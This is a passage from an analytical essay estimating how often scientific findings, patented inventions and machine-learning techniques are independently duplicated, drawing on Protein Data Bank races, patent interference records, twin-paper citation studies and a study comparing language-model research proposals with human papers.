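Competition also varies within a field for reasons unrelated to the type of contribution. *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, another interview study, found that fear of being scooped was more common among researchers who work on humans and animals than among plant scientists. Both groups produce empirical findings, but research on humans and animals is more crowded. Research can also become crowded when scientists agree on which questions matter, because many of them then work on the same few problems.

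Suppose that 80% of one field's projects are empirical findings with a 3% risk of being scooped, and the other 20% are conceptual frameworks with a 0.5% risk. The field's average risk is 2.5%, the same as in a second field that produces only theorems, each with a 2.5% risk. A survey would find no difference between the two fields, although empirical findings in the first are six times as likely to be scooped as conceptual frameworks.

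This averaging hides the risk of being scooped most for new frameworks, because they are rare. If they make up 1% of a field's projects, raising their risk from zero to 10% raises the field's average by only 0.1 percentage points. In a sample of Hagstrom's size, that would mean about one more person reporting that they had been scooped.

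## Empirical findings made with shared instruments and data

Researchers who use the same kind of instrument or data tend to duplicate each other's findings. When an instrument or dataset becomes available to several groups at about the same time, they can all study targets that nobody could study before. Several groups choose the same target, and because it has one right answer, every group that does the work well gets the same result.

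A spectacle-maker in the Netherlands applied for a patent on the telescope in October 1608, and in less than three years four people had used telescopes to see sunspots. Thomas Harriot drew them in England in December 1610, and Johannes Fabricius, Christoph Scheiner and Galileo had seen them by the end of spring 1611. Fabricius published first, in June 1611, followed by Scheiner in January 1612 and Galileo in 1613. Harriot never published. It took hardly any insight to choose the sun as a target, because anyone with a telescope would sooner or later try it.

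Groups using different machines can also make the same finding. On 11 November 1974, two teams of physicists announced the same new particle, which still has a double name, the J/psi. Samuel Ting's team at Brookhaven, near New York, fired protons at beryllium and measured the pairs of electrons and positrons that came out. Burton Richter's team at Stanford collided electrons with positrons. Ting's team had seen signs of the particle for some weeks and was still checking them when Richter's team found it over a weekend. A third group, at Frascati in Italy, saw it a few days later, but its finding wasn't independent because it had heard which energy to try.

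Two teams also discovered the accelerating expansion of the universe. Both measured distances with a type of supernova, or exploding star, whose true brightness astronomers can work out, and both expected to learn how quickly gravity was slowing the expansion. In early 1998 both reported that it was speeding up. One team's paper appeared that September and the other's in June 1999. The teams knew that they were competing, but each had gathered its own supernovae. Pursuing the same question was enough for them to duplicate each other's finding, even though nobody had foreseen the answer.

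Famous cases like these can't give us a rate. For that we need a field that keeps records of the losers.

### Races in the Protein Data Bank

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) found such records in structural biology. Scientists take their protein crystals to a synchrotron, a large shared source of intense x-rays, and journals require them to deposit the resulting model in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The Data Bank keeps the model confidential until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, or for a year if no paper appears.

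The deposit and release dates are enough to identify a race. Suppose team A is the first to release the structure of a protein. If team B had deposited its own structure before that release, B had finished without seeing A's model, and A scooped B.

One such race was to determine the structure of an enzyme called P450cam bound to its partner protein. A team at Leiden University collected its x-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine released its structure on 19 June and Leiden on 21 August. While its paper was under review, the Leiden team learned that it had lost, and added that Irvine's arrangement of the proteins was "essentially identical with ours".

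From 1999 to 2017, Hill and Stein count 1,611 races involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 4.9%. Of these, 1,668 lost, which is 2.5% of all projects. They also give the chance of being scooped as 2.9%, using a slightly larger sample. The difference probably comes from near-ties, since their main count excludes companion papers and pairs that came out within two weeks of each other. (Clancy, who worked from an earlier version, describes the 2.9% as a share of proteins, but in the published paper it is the share of projects that lost.)

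The count depends on how similar two proteins must be to count as the same. Hill and Stein accept any pair whose sequences of amino acids, the units that make up a protein, are at least 50% similar. In *Online Appendix for: Scooped!* (2024), they checked this threshold by comparing the titles of the winning and losing papers, which were about as alike for pairs at 50% similarity as for identical proteins. Partial overlap may be a bigger problem. In 32% of the races, at least one team was working on a structure with several distinct components, and its rival may have solved only one of them.

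Release order is also an imperfect guide to who published first. The team that released first also published first in 83% of the 99 races where Hill and Stein had both publication dates. A mismatch affects which team we call the loser, but not whether the result was a duplicate.

### What the 5% leaves out

Late-stage races include only cases in which both teams finished. Hill and Stein separately identify 1,778 projects in which a rival released a structure after the team had collected its x-ray data but before it had deposited its own. Including these would double the share of projects that lost a race, to about 5%. Some may not be true duplicates, because the later team might have been studying a related protein from another species. The count may also miss some duplicates, because about a fifth of deposits have no collection date and teams that gave up before depositing left no record.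 For a team that already has its data, 5% seems a better guess at the chance of losing a race than 2.9%.

Most deposits aren't attempts at something new, either, since each group of similar proteins has six deposits on average and only one can be the first. *Race to the Bottom*, a companion paper by Hill and Stein (2025), includes only the first structure of each protein, and only where it was the sole structure in its paper. About 8% of the first structures from ordinary laboratories were in a race. This is the closest figure we have to the share of new empirical results that are multiples, and it is well above the share of projects that are scooped.

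The dates can also be used to directly measure counterfactual delay, which is very rarely possible. In the late-stage races, the loser released its structure about four months after the winner on average, so science would have waited roughly that long if the winner had given up. The gap is about two years for teams that lost before depositing, but much of that is a reaction to losing. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to release than teams scooped after depositing. They added more structures to their papers and wrote more about what the protein does.

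We don't know how much later another team would have solved the other 92% of first structures. No second team was close to finishing, but one might have started the following year.

### What losing costs, and what scientists expect

Losing a race does less harm than most scientists think. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 scientists with papers linked to the Data Bank and described to them a promising project that was finished but not yet published. They asked how likely the project was to be scooped, and what would happen if a rival's paper came out in *Science*. The table compares the average answers with the records. Its last column covers the races most like the one in the survey, where a team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser learned of its defeat soon after depositing.

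| | Scientists' estimate | All projects | Similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped | 27% | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Chance that a scooped project gets published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by the scooped paper | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Only 9% of the scientists contacted took part, and those who worry about rivals may have been more willing to answer. They may also have defined being scooped more broadly, since a rival's paper on the same protein can spoil a project without containing the same structure, and the Data Bank wouldn't show that as a race. Still, the respondents' estimate is more than three times the rate for even the most similar projects.

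A scooped paper receives 21% fewer citations than the paper that beat it, or 44% of the pair's total. Most of this gap comes from publication in a less prominent journal, and it shrinks to 4% after controlling for the journal. Scooped researchers in this field therefore have good reason to publish, which keeps their duplicates visible. In a field where the first to publish gets all the credit, more of them would abandon their papers, and those duplicates would not be counted.

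Differences in reputation can also hide duplicates. A well-known laboratory that beat a lesser-known one received 65% of the pair's citations, while a lesser-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Historians who start from well-known names will therefore tend to miss the lesser-known laboratory's work, sometimes even when it came first.

### Why structural biology, and how far it generalises

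Hill and Stein chose structural biology because it avoids three problems. In most fields it is hard to tell whether two projects address the same question, to measure how close their results are, and to find the projects that researchers abandoned after being scooped. They contrast it with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage can differ so much in method and setting that the earlier one doesn't scoop the later. In structural biology, 91% of structures come from the same technique, and each project targets a known protein.

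The features that make duplicates easy to count may also make them more common. Two correct structures of the same protein are close substitutes, unlike two good studies of a wage policy. Crystallographers are also unusually secretive, because their projects are expensive and a rival who sees the result can easily imitate it. This secrecy makes duplication harder to avoid. In the survey, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never circulate findings before journal publication. When the field was small, crystallographers avoided projects they knew a colleague had begun, but this custom broke down as the field grew.

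Only about 5% of projects ended up in a race, probably because there were so many targets. The Data Bank contains about 30,000 groups of similar proteins, and many more were available to study, whereas early telescope users had only one sun to observe. In Price's model, *m* (the average number of discoverers per findable result) was high for sunspots and is low for most proteins, although both are empirical findings with one right answer. This suggests that shared instruments make duplication possible, and that the number of researchers per target then largely determines how common it is.

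This makes it risky to apply the 5% figure to other empirical work. We would expect far more duplication among hundreds of physicists using a large detector to look for one predicted particle than in an insect survey with one specialist for each family.

### When scientists can tell what will matter

Researchers don't spread themselves evenly over the available targets. Hill and Stein tested whether they crowd onto important ones, using a measure of importance that doesn't depend on what happened after publication. For each protein, they gathered more than 4,000 variables that a scientist could have known before starting, such as its type, the species it comes from, the gene that codes for it and the number of papers that already mentioned it. They used a statistical procedure to pick out the useful variables and predict how highly the paper on the protein's structure would rank in citations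 over its first three years. They call this prediction the project's *potential*.

Researchers can't observe how many teams start work on a protein, so they use late-stage races as a proxy for the number of competitors. A structure at the 10th percentile of potential had about a 6% chance of being in a race, compared with nearly 10% at the 90th percentile. Human proteins, which are more likely to matter for medicine, were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins from other species.

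Foreseeable importance increases duplication by more than half, but about nine in ten of the most promising structures still had no rival close behind. The real link is probably stronger, because the predictions are an imperfect measure of what specialists expected. They explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, and specialists surely know things about a protein that its catalogue entry doesn't include.

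A comparison between two kinds of laboratory supports the same conclusion. Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams that solve a wide variety of proteins to make later structures easier to work out, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of those proteins. They use the same methods as other laboratories, but 3% of their first structures were in a race, compared with 8% for the others. Their proteins had appeared in about two earlier papers on average, against nearly seven for the other laboratories' proteins. The choice of target may not account for the whole difference, because these groups also deposit their structures about a year sooner after collecting the data, which gives rivals less time to catch up. Still, the comparison shows that duplication rates can differ by a factor of more than two within a single type of contribution.

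Hill and Stein ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked each to imagine having early results that would probably lead to a paper, and randomly assigned whether it would be in a top journal or a middling one. Those assigned the middling journal put the chance that another team was working on something very similar at 57%, compared with 72% for those assigned the top journal. They also asked scientists in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology. Scientists in every field expected more competition for the more promising project, but the difference was largest in structural biology.

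These are beliefs, and we have just seen that structural biologists overestimate their risk. The difference between fields fits Hill and Stein's argument that important projects attract more competitors only if researchers can tell in advance which projects are important and agree about it. In structural biology, the unsolved problems are already known. The link between importance and competition should be weaker where the problems are not known in advance, or for what Hill and Stein call "the search to open new lines of inquiry". Nobody has tested this prediction with records of actual races.

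Structures with high potential came out more than two months faster than those with low potential and fitted the x-ray data less well, apparently because competing teams hurried. Later deposits of the same proteins recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. A second structure of an important protein is often better than the first, so the duplicated work isn't simply wasted.

### Twin papers across biomedicine

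Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* (2020) uses a method based on citations, which also works outside structural biology. When later authors repeatedly cite two papers side by side in the same brackets, they probably regard both as sources for the same idea. Clancy reports that Bikard applied this method to PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found 10,927 pairs. The paired papers had similar wording and came out close together, often back to back in the same issue.

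The share of papers that have a twin depends almost entirely on how many of the 29.3 million papers PubMed held could have qualified, and nobody has reported that number. Each paper needed at least five citations, and Bikard needed the full text of at least three later papers that cited both twins. Bikard identified twins for fewer than 0.04% of all PubMed papers, but this isn't the rate of duplication because most papers never had a chance to qualify.

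| Share of papers that could qualify | Twin pairs per 100 such papers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 3.7 |

Clancy suggests that the rate is well below 3% if at least one paper in 100 could qualify. The rate is 3.7% at exactly one in 100, so the eligible share would have to be somewhat higher, but the general point holds if a reasonable share of papers were eligible.

Hill and Stein point out that Bikard's method misses a multiple if one paper drew most of the citations or if the losing team never published. Their own main count leaves out companion papers, which Bikard's method finds most easily. The two methods could therefore produce very different rates for the same field without either being wrong.

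Citations can also mislead when used to judge whether two results were independent. A third of the scooped papers in the Data Bank races cite the winner, usually because the scooped team learned of the winning paper after solving the structure but before publishing. Removing pairs in which one paper cites the other would therefore exclude many true multiples.

### When few people have access

If shared access produces duplicates, restricting it should reduce them. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper, made better microscope lenses than almost anyone else in the seventeenth century and kept his best methods secret. In October 1676 he wrote to the Royal Society in London about tiny living things in water, some of them bacteria. Robert Hooke saw them in November 1677, but he had Leeuwenhoek's description to guide him, so this was a replication. No independent discoverer of bacteria from that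 period is known. Other people did report some of Leeuwenhoek's other discoveries, for which weaker lenses were good enough. Jan Swammerdam seems to have seen red blood cells before him, and Nicolaas Hartsoeker claimed to have found sperm cells independently.

Modern observatories deliberately restrict access. Astronomers who win time on a space telescope typically get sole use of their data for six or twelve months, and under the Hubble telescope's rules, astronomers are asked to justify repeating an existing observation. These rules prevent duplicates, but if the first team did nothing with its data, others could still make the findings once the exclusive period ended. A low duplication rate for such data would therefore mostly reflect the rules rather than how hard the findings are to replace.

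Keeping data private reduces duplication if rivals have no other way to get the data, but it may not if they do. Rival teams that submit structures to the Protein Data Bank can grow their own crystals, and confidentiality keeps them from learning that they have a competitor until it is too late to change course. The supernova teams could likewise find their own supernovae.

Opening up data brings in more researchers, but it may also widen the range of questions they study. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving Data Access Democratizes and Diversifies Science*, studied what happened when images from the Landsat satellites became cheaper and easier to share. Research using the images grew, and the newcomers tended to study neglected regions close to home and to introduce new topics. The study didn't count duplicates, but Price's model suggests that the effect on duplication depends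 on whether newcomers bring new targets. If *m* is 0.1, about 5% of found results are multiples. Four times as many researchers would raise that to 19% if they worked on the same targets, but it would stay at 5% if the number of targets also quadrupled.

In *Redefining the Scientific Method*, Alexander Krauss (2024) examined all Nobel Prize discoveries along with other major ones and concluded that all of them required sophisticated methods or instruments. If so, a discovery often becomes possible only when the right tool arrives, and anyone else with that tool could in principle have made it. But his category includes statistical methods, so most modern research would qualify, including research that led nowhere. He also examined only successes. To learn whether instruments make discoveries replaceable, we would need to know how many people had each instrument and how many of them were studying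 the same thing.

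## Incremental techniques, from patents to machine learning

Inventors often arrive at the same technique, even though they have more room to differ than teams solving the same protein, who should get the same structure. Two teams that want to make the same machine faster, for example, may change different parts of it. The patent scholar Mark Lemley gives several reasons for the duplication in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). Many people respond to the same new demand, or to the end of the same constraint. If batteries suddenly became much cheaper and lasted longer, several inventors would think of making portable versions of devices that used to need a socket. Most inventions are also small steps in a sequence, rather than flashes of genius that could come at any time. The thirteenth step will probably come after the twelfth, so everyone who has reached the twelfth is in a position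 to take it. Finally, the laws of physics limit which designs will work.

These pressures are especially strong in machine learning. Researchers use much the same software and often start from the same trained models. When a popular method is too slow or needs too much memory, everyone who uses it runs into the same bottleneck. Public benchmarks, which are standard test problems with published scores, let researchers see where the best methods fall short and quickly find out whether a change helps. As a result, many people see the same few obvious next steps.

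But people who work on the same bottleneck don't always choose the same solution. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gives an example from language models that have many specialised parts, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them at a time. If the experts don't all fit in fast memory, fetching the missing ones slows the model down. One team retrained the router to favour experts it had used recently. An AI-written proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need, so that they could be loaded early. The two count as duplicates only if we compare problems rather than solutions, and that choice can change the duplication rate several times over.

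### What patent disputes record

Patent examiners must decide whether two inventions are the same, so patents provide unusually good records of duplicated techniques. Until March 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two independent parties claimed the same invention at nearly the same time, the patent office opened an *interference*. Three judges then examined laboratory notebooks and testimony to establish who first had the idea and who first made it work.

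Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by about 6.3 million patent applications and gets a rate of 0.02%. He describes these as applications that ended in a patent, but 6.3 million is probably the number of all applications. According to Lemley, the patent office issued about 220,000 patents in 2010, and 17 years at that pace would produce only 3.7 million. Dividing by granted patents would roughly double the rate, and counting both parties to each dispute would double it again, but it would still be below 0.1%.

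The rate is so low partly because interferences were expensive. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, put the typical cost at more than $650,000 in attorney fees, so later applicants often gave up the disputed claims. The collection of decisions may also be incomplete. Kingston (2004), in *Light on simultaneous invention from US Patent Office "Interference" records*, reports about 200 cases a year, while 1,329 decisions over 17 years is only 78 a year. The office also imposed strict time limits to keep out inventions copied from published applications. For example, two pending applications had to be filed no more than three months apart, which also excluded slower independent inventors.

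Some of the disputes that did reach a decision involved inventors who weren't fully independent. In one case, both parties had found that an electrical discharge strengthened the bond between an artificial lens for the eye and the struts that hold it in place. A team at Allergan had the idea in 1985 and made it work in December 1987. Larry Blake both had the idea and made it work in August 1987, and the judges gave him priority. But Blake had consulted for Allergan on other work until that April, and employees testified that the research department had no secrets and that he would have known about the project.

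Ganguli and colleagues found that opposing inventors were 1.4 to 4 times as likely to live in the same area as pairs of inventors who worked on similar technology at the same time. Kingston found that the parties were usually large, advanced firms, often responding to a common stimulus such as a talk at a specialist conference. Both results support the view that people independently develop the same technique because they share the knowledge behind it. They also show that shared knowledge is hard to distinguish from a shared idea. The judges found that one party had taken the whole invention from the other in only one of the 1,329 cases.

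The number of parties per dispute roughly indicates how many duplicates the decisions leave out. Of the 1,329 cases, 1,301 had two parties, 24 had three and four had more. In Price's model, the ratio of triplets to pairs is *m*/3, so *m* is about 0.055 here. At that value, 2.7% of inventions would be multiples, more than a hundred times the rate of interferences. This estimate shouldn't carry much weight, because it assumes that all inventions are equally easy to duplicate and that pairs and triplets were equally likely to reach the judges. But it suggests that interferences capture only a tiny fraction of duplicate inventions.

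### Overlaps that never reached a judge

Thompson and Kuhn found many more duplicates by looking at ordinary patent examinations. When an earlier document already describes a claimed invention, the examiner rejects the claim for lack of novelty and names the document. The patent office keeps a new application secret for 18 months by default, so a later applicant who filed within that time probably didn't know about the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn count such a pair as a race. They extracted these rejections from more than four million documents and estimated that 10–11% of patents were in a race.

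Most of these overlaps were partial. In April 2005, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way to identify events in the heart, and eight months later its competitor Pacesetter applied for one that partly overlapped with it. Both got patents, but Pacesetter had to accept a narrower one. Across all races, 67% of the losers still got a patent. The other 33% gave up, compared with about 12% of the winners. If we count a race as a full duplicate only when the loser gave up, the 10–11% falls to about 3.5%. Even that is probably too high, since some losers would have abandoned their applications anyway.

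The share of patents in races was 15.7% in computing, 13% in communications, 10.1% in semiconductors and 4.9% in biotechnology. Thompson and Kuhn don't know why the shares differ, but they suggest that computing patents may require smaller steps. That would fit the chance account, since an invention that combines fewer ideas is more likely to be made twice. But biotechnology has stronger patents, which could discourage firms from entering a race they expect to lose, and it may have fewer direct competitors.

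A third count measures overlap with much older patents. Clancy takes his data from an earlier version of Cotropia and Schwartz (2025), *Patents Used in Patent Office Rejections as Indicators of Value*, which covers 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners used about 14% of them to reject applications filed between 2008 and 2017 for lack of novelty. Not every rejected application was a reinvention. In 2005, the founder of the camera company GoPro applied for a patent on a camera harness for the wrist or arm. The examiner rejected many of his 47 claims because a 1982 patent on a harness for carrying a camera against the body already covered them. He dropped those claims and got a patent on 17 others.

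Clancy tries to remove partial overlaps like this one. In another sample, 56% of applications received a novelty rejection at some point and 32% never became patents. If all the failures were due to a lack of novelty, they would make up 57% (32/56) of the applications that received a novelty rejection. Multiplying 14% by 57% gives 8%, which Clancy treats as the most that could have been reinvented in a decade. It isn't quite an upper limit, because examiners can use one patent against several applications, which raises the chance that at least one fails above 57%.

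| Count | Rate | What counts as a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Interference decisions | 0.02% of applications | A dispute over one invention that ended in a decision |
| Patent races | 10–11% of patents | Some overlap with an application filed less than 18 months apart |
| Later novelty rejections | 14% of patents in a decade | Some overlap with an application filed later |
| Clancy's estimate | 8% of patents in a decade | An overlap that could have sunk the later application |

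These rates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The first counts expensive disputes, the second counts overlaps between people working at the same time, and the last two count overlaps with people who could have looked up the patent. None of the rates include inventors who looked up the patent and chose another project. Clancy notes that the 8% may also include people who copied a patented invention and failed to make their version different enough.

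Taken literally, 8% in a decade is an annual rediscovery probability of about 0.8%, which would leave 85% of dropped inventions still missing after 20 years. But that rate comes from a period when the patents were already public. *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) found that publishing patent applications reduces the overlap between inventions. Clancy describes another study, by Lück and colleagues, in which earlier publication reduced overlaps with pending applications by 5–15%. Without publication, the annual probability would therefore probably be higher than 0.8%.

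### Whether major inventions are different

Lemley makes a much stronger claim, that two or more teams arrived at almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. He relies partly on Ogburn and Thomas, who he says found that inventors rarely have an idea that nobody else develops independently. Their list can't show this, because they collected only multiples. He also cites evidence that 90–98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors. This shows that most alleged infringers aren't copiers, but not that most inventions are multiples, because patent owners have little reason to sue over an invention that nobody else wants to use.

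The rest of his case is a history of famous inventions. He lists eight people who developed steamboats at about the same time, three more than Ogburn and Thomas named, and argues that James Watt contributed a particular version of the steam engine, not the idea of one. In *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson say he gets the facts wrong about Watt, Edison, the Wright brothers and others. Lemley defended his account in *Lemley Responds* (2011). As with Ogburn and Thomas's steamboats, whether an invention counts as duplicated partly depends on how broadly we describe it.

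A weaker version of Lemley's claim is probably right. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners were more likely to use a patent to reject other applications if its owner kept paying to renew it or went to court over it. More people seem to work on valuable inventions, as they do on promising proteins. So it is possible that most famous inventions are multiples while about nine in ten patents aren't in a race.

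Watt's engine also shows why a technique can be replaceable even if nobody duplicates it. His patents were so broad that other inventors had to look for different designs, and Lemley says it was one of these designs that made steam engines practical. People want a technique for what it does, so a different technique can often replace it, whereas the only substitute for a protein structure is another structure of the same protein. Counting duplicates will therefore tend to underestimate how well a field could manage without a particular technique.

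### Concurrent work in machine learning

Nobody seems to have measured how often machine-learning researchers are scooped. *Position* (2024), a paper in favour of publishing negative results, argues that the field has so many researchers that they are bound to work on the same problems and discover similar methods. By 2023, the field was producing more than 4,000 papers a month. Duplication may be worst for methods that don't work. Once a team publishes a successful method, others can stop looking for it. But any number of teams can repeat a failure that nobody publishes, and a count of papers would not include these duplicates.

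The count of ICLR papers described earlier found only four same-topic pairs among nearly 484,000. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* suggests that researchers post preprints so quickly that parallel discoveries turn into chains, in which each paper cites the one before. But the study probably excluded the clearest cases of concurrent work, because it accepted a pair as simultaneous only if neither paper cited the other. The same rule would exclude about a third of the protein races. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, which the ICLR study took as its model, uses such citations as the evidence of independent discovery. Of the 80 highly cited papers checked by hand for that earlier study, 34 explicitly mentioned an independent counterpart.

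Zhong and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate of duplication, although they were studying something else. They collected papers from January to August 2026 in four areas of machine learning and had a language model summarise each paper's problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then compared each paper with the five most similar papers. The table shows how many papers had at least one match.

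| Area | Papers | Same problem | Same approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning systems | 5,188 | 28% | 4.0% |
| Code generation | 3,375 | 25% | 4.2% |
| World models (which predict how an environment will change) | 1,867 | 25% | 7.1% |
| Automated research | 1,136 | 19% | 4.5% |

Papers were between 3.5 and 7 times as likely to share a problem as an approach. The last column is an upper limit on duplicated techniques among the papers compared, because a paper could match one neighbour on its problem and another on its approach, rather than a single neighbour on both. It doesn't measure how often papers were scooped, since a paper from July may have taken its approach from one posted in February. Some duplicates may also be missing, because the model compared each paper with only five others.

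If a team in one of these areas gave up, somebody else might well work on the same problem, but probably with a different approach. Whether that matters depends on how much better the abandoned approach would have been.

### Two cases with dates

In September and October 2022, three teams published nearly the same way to train image generators. The generators in question start with random noise and move it in small steps until it becomes a picture. Earlier methods of this type, called continuous normalizing flows, usually had to simulate the whole journey during training, which was slow. The new method avoids this. It takes a sample of noise *x*₀ and a real image *x*₁ and picks a point on the straight line between them,

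*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t**x*₁,

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. It then trains a neural network to predict the direction of travel, *x*₁ − *x*₀, from *x*ₜ and *t*.

Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu posted their version, *rectified flow*, on 7 September. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden posted *stochastic interpolants* on 30 September, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues posted *flow matching* on 6 October. The three papers differ in what they add. Rectified flow repeats the training to make the paths straighter, and stochastic interpolants allow other curves between noise and image. Flow matching includes, as a special case, the paths used by diffusion models, which were the leading image generators at the time.

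Lipman and colleagues cite the other two papers as concurrent work. All three appeared at ICLR in 2023, but because of those citations, the ICLR study's check could not have paired flow matching with either of the others. If the first team had not published, the central technique would have appeared at most a month later. We know much less about the additions. For example, the other teams might not have thought of repeating the training.

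A year later, two teams made the same discovery about how language models learn from examples. If a prompt contains a few pairs of words and their opposites, a model will usually give the opposite of a new word. On 23 October 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues posted a paper showing that they could extract a list of numbers, which they called a *function vector*, that represents this task inside the model. When they added these numbers back into the model during an unrelated prompt, it would produce an opposite without any examples. Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson posted a paper the next day describing the same discovery in terms of *task vectors*.

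The papers appeared one day apart, so neither team could have built its study on the other's preprint. Their vectors differ, though, because Todd and colleagues averaged the output of a few selected components of the model, while Hendel and colleagues copied the model's whole internal state at one position. In a survey about being scooped, either team could reasonably answer yes or no.

Both cases fit the explanation based on tools and bottlenecks. Anyone working on normalizing flows knew training was too slow, and diffusion models had shown that a simple prediction task could work very well instead. Anyone studying language models could download one and copy numbers from one run into another. But two famous coincidences, like Ogburn and Thomas's list, can't be used to estimate how often duplication happens.

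### Techniques for AI alignment

Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend, has produced several near-duplicates since 2023, though the teams were more independent in some cases than in others. If only the number of researchers mattered, we would expect few duplicates, because far fewer people work on alignment than on machine learning as a whole.

One example involves sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find out what a language model represents. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the neurons' combined activity into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted a paper applying the technique to language models in September 2023, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a much longer study about three weeks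 later. Neither team could have done its work in response to the other's paper. But in December 2022, Lee Sharkey, later one of Cunningham's co-authors, had published an interim report with two colleagues on using sparse autoencoders for this purpose. The idea was therefore already public, and the two teams duplicated its successful use. This resembles the patent disputes that Kingston traced to a common stimulus.

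Steering vectors have a similar history. They change a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activity while it runs, without retraining. Nishant Subramani and colleagues used the term in a 2022 paper. In May 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues changed the tone of a model's writing by adding the difference between its activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Less than four weeks later, Kenneth Li and colleagues posted a method that shifts activity in a direction associated with true statements, and tested it on a public benchmark of truthfulness. The two groups had different goals and chose their directions differently, so we could also count these as two techniques rather than one.

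The clearest coincidence in results is from October 2025, when two teams with no authors in common, one led by Daniel Tan and the other by Nevan Wichers, posted papers on training a model with data that shows bad behaviour. Both found that if the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour, the model is less likely to show it later, when the prompts no longer ask for it. Both called this *inoculation prompting*. Two teams are unlikely to choose such an unusual name by chance, so they had presumably been in contact before posting. They may still have had the idea independently, but the near-identical dates are much weaker evidence of that than they are for function vectors, because teams that know about each other can arrange to publish together.

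These cases suggest that alignment techniques can be about as easy to duplicate as other techniques in machine learning. The field may be small, but its members use the same models and read the same posts, and a few problems draw much of their attention. (Whether alignment's concepts are as replaceable is a separate question.)

### Ideas from language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to suggest what to study, which could change how often researchers duplicate each other's work. Zhong and colleagues designed *IdeaTaste* to compare such suggestions with human research. They gave six models the literature through 2025 and had each model write sets of 300 proposals in each of four research areas. They then compared the proposals with one another and with papers people published in 2026.

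When the models chose their own topics, they repeated themselves a lot. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of each proposal's content matched a similar proposal from the same model, giving more weight to features that human papers rarely share. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 81–87% of the content had a match, depending on the area. The figure for human papers was 12–16%, even though some areas had thousands of them, which gave many more chances of a match.

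The same model's matched share fell considerably, to between 37% and 48%, when each proposal was assigned its own topic and later ones could draw on earlier ones. Another model, K2 Horizon, came within half a percentage point of the human figure in one area. Many researchers asking the same model an open question will therefore probably get similar ideas, but this is much less of a problem if they already know what they want to work on.

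The models were much worse at anticipating what people would do. On average, their proposals matched the ideas in human papers at 18% of the level at which those papers matched one another. Part of the gap could have come from comparing 300 proposals with thousands of papers, so Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, up to 17 times the original number. The matches increased slowly and plateaued well below the human level.

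The proposals resembled human research much more closely in general direction than in specific problems and approaches. Zhong and colleagues labelled each document in one area, automated research, with the task it addressed and the method it used. The human papers covered 200 tasks, 268 methods and 2,871 task-method combinations. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used 3,441 combinations when it had assigned topics and access to earlier proposals. These accounted for about half of human usage. Choosing at random from the roughly 54,000 possible combinations would have included only about 6% of the human ones. Yet under the same conditions, with 300 proposals, the model matched only 3.1% of the human papers' problems and 0.3% of their approaches.

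This is roughly what we would expect if the zeitgeist account holds for broad directions and the chance account for details. The existing literature leads people and models to the same combinations of task and method, but each combination allows many specific techniques. These models would therefore be poor substitutes for a missing researcher, at least if we want the same technique.

The models might still produce different techniques that are just as good, so Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the human papers' expected success at 71 on average and the proposals' at 50. The gap was wider between papers that matched no proposal (72) and proposals that matched no paper (47). In the reviewers' opinion, therefore, the models' unusual ideas were mostly not good ones that people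 had overlooked.

Most of the six models were small, and they couldn't test their proposals. Stronger models that can run experiments may do better, but in this study more capable models didn't match more human ideas. The oldest model, Llama 4 Scout, had the most matches and the lowest-rated proposals. Its proposals may have been vague enough to resemble many papers, in which case some of the matches are weak evidence that the model could have replaced anyone.

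## Mathematical theorems

Duplicates should be easier to recognise among theorems than among patents. Inventors can often replace one technique with another, but any two correct proofs of a theorem establish the same statement, even if they have nothing else in common. Nobody seems to have used this to measure how often theorems are duplicated, and Hagstrom's survey included too few recently scooped mathematicians to estimate a rate.

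Mathematicians prove a theorem more than once in three situations. In the first, someone has published the statement as a conjecture, so many people know what they are trying to prove. In the second, nobody has stated it, so two people must first think of the same question. In the third, a proof already exists somewhere that later mathematicians don't look.

### The prime number theorem

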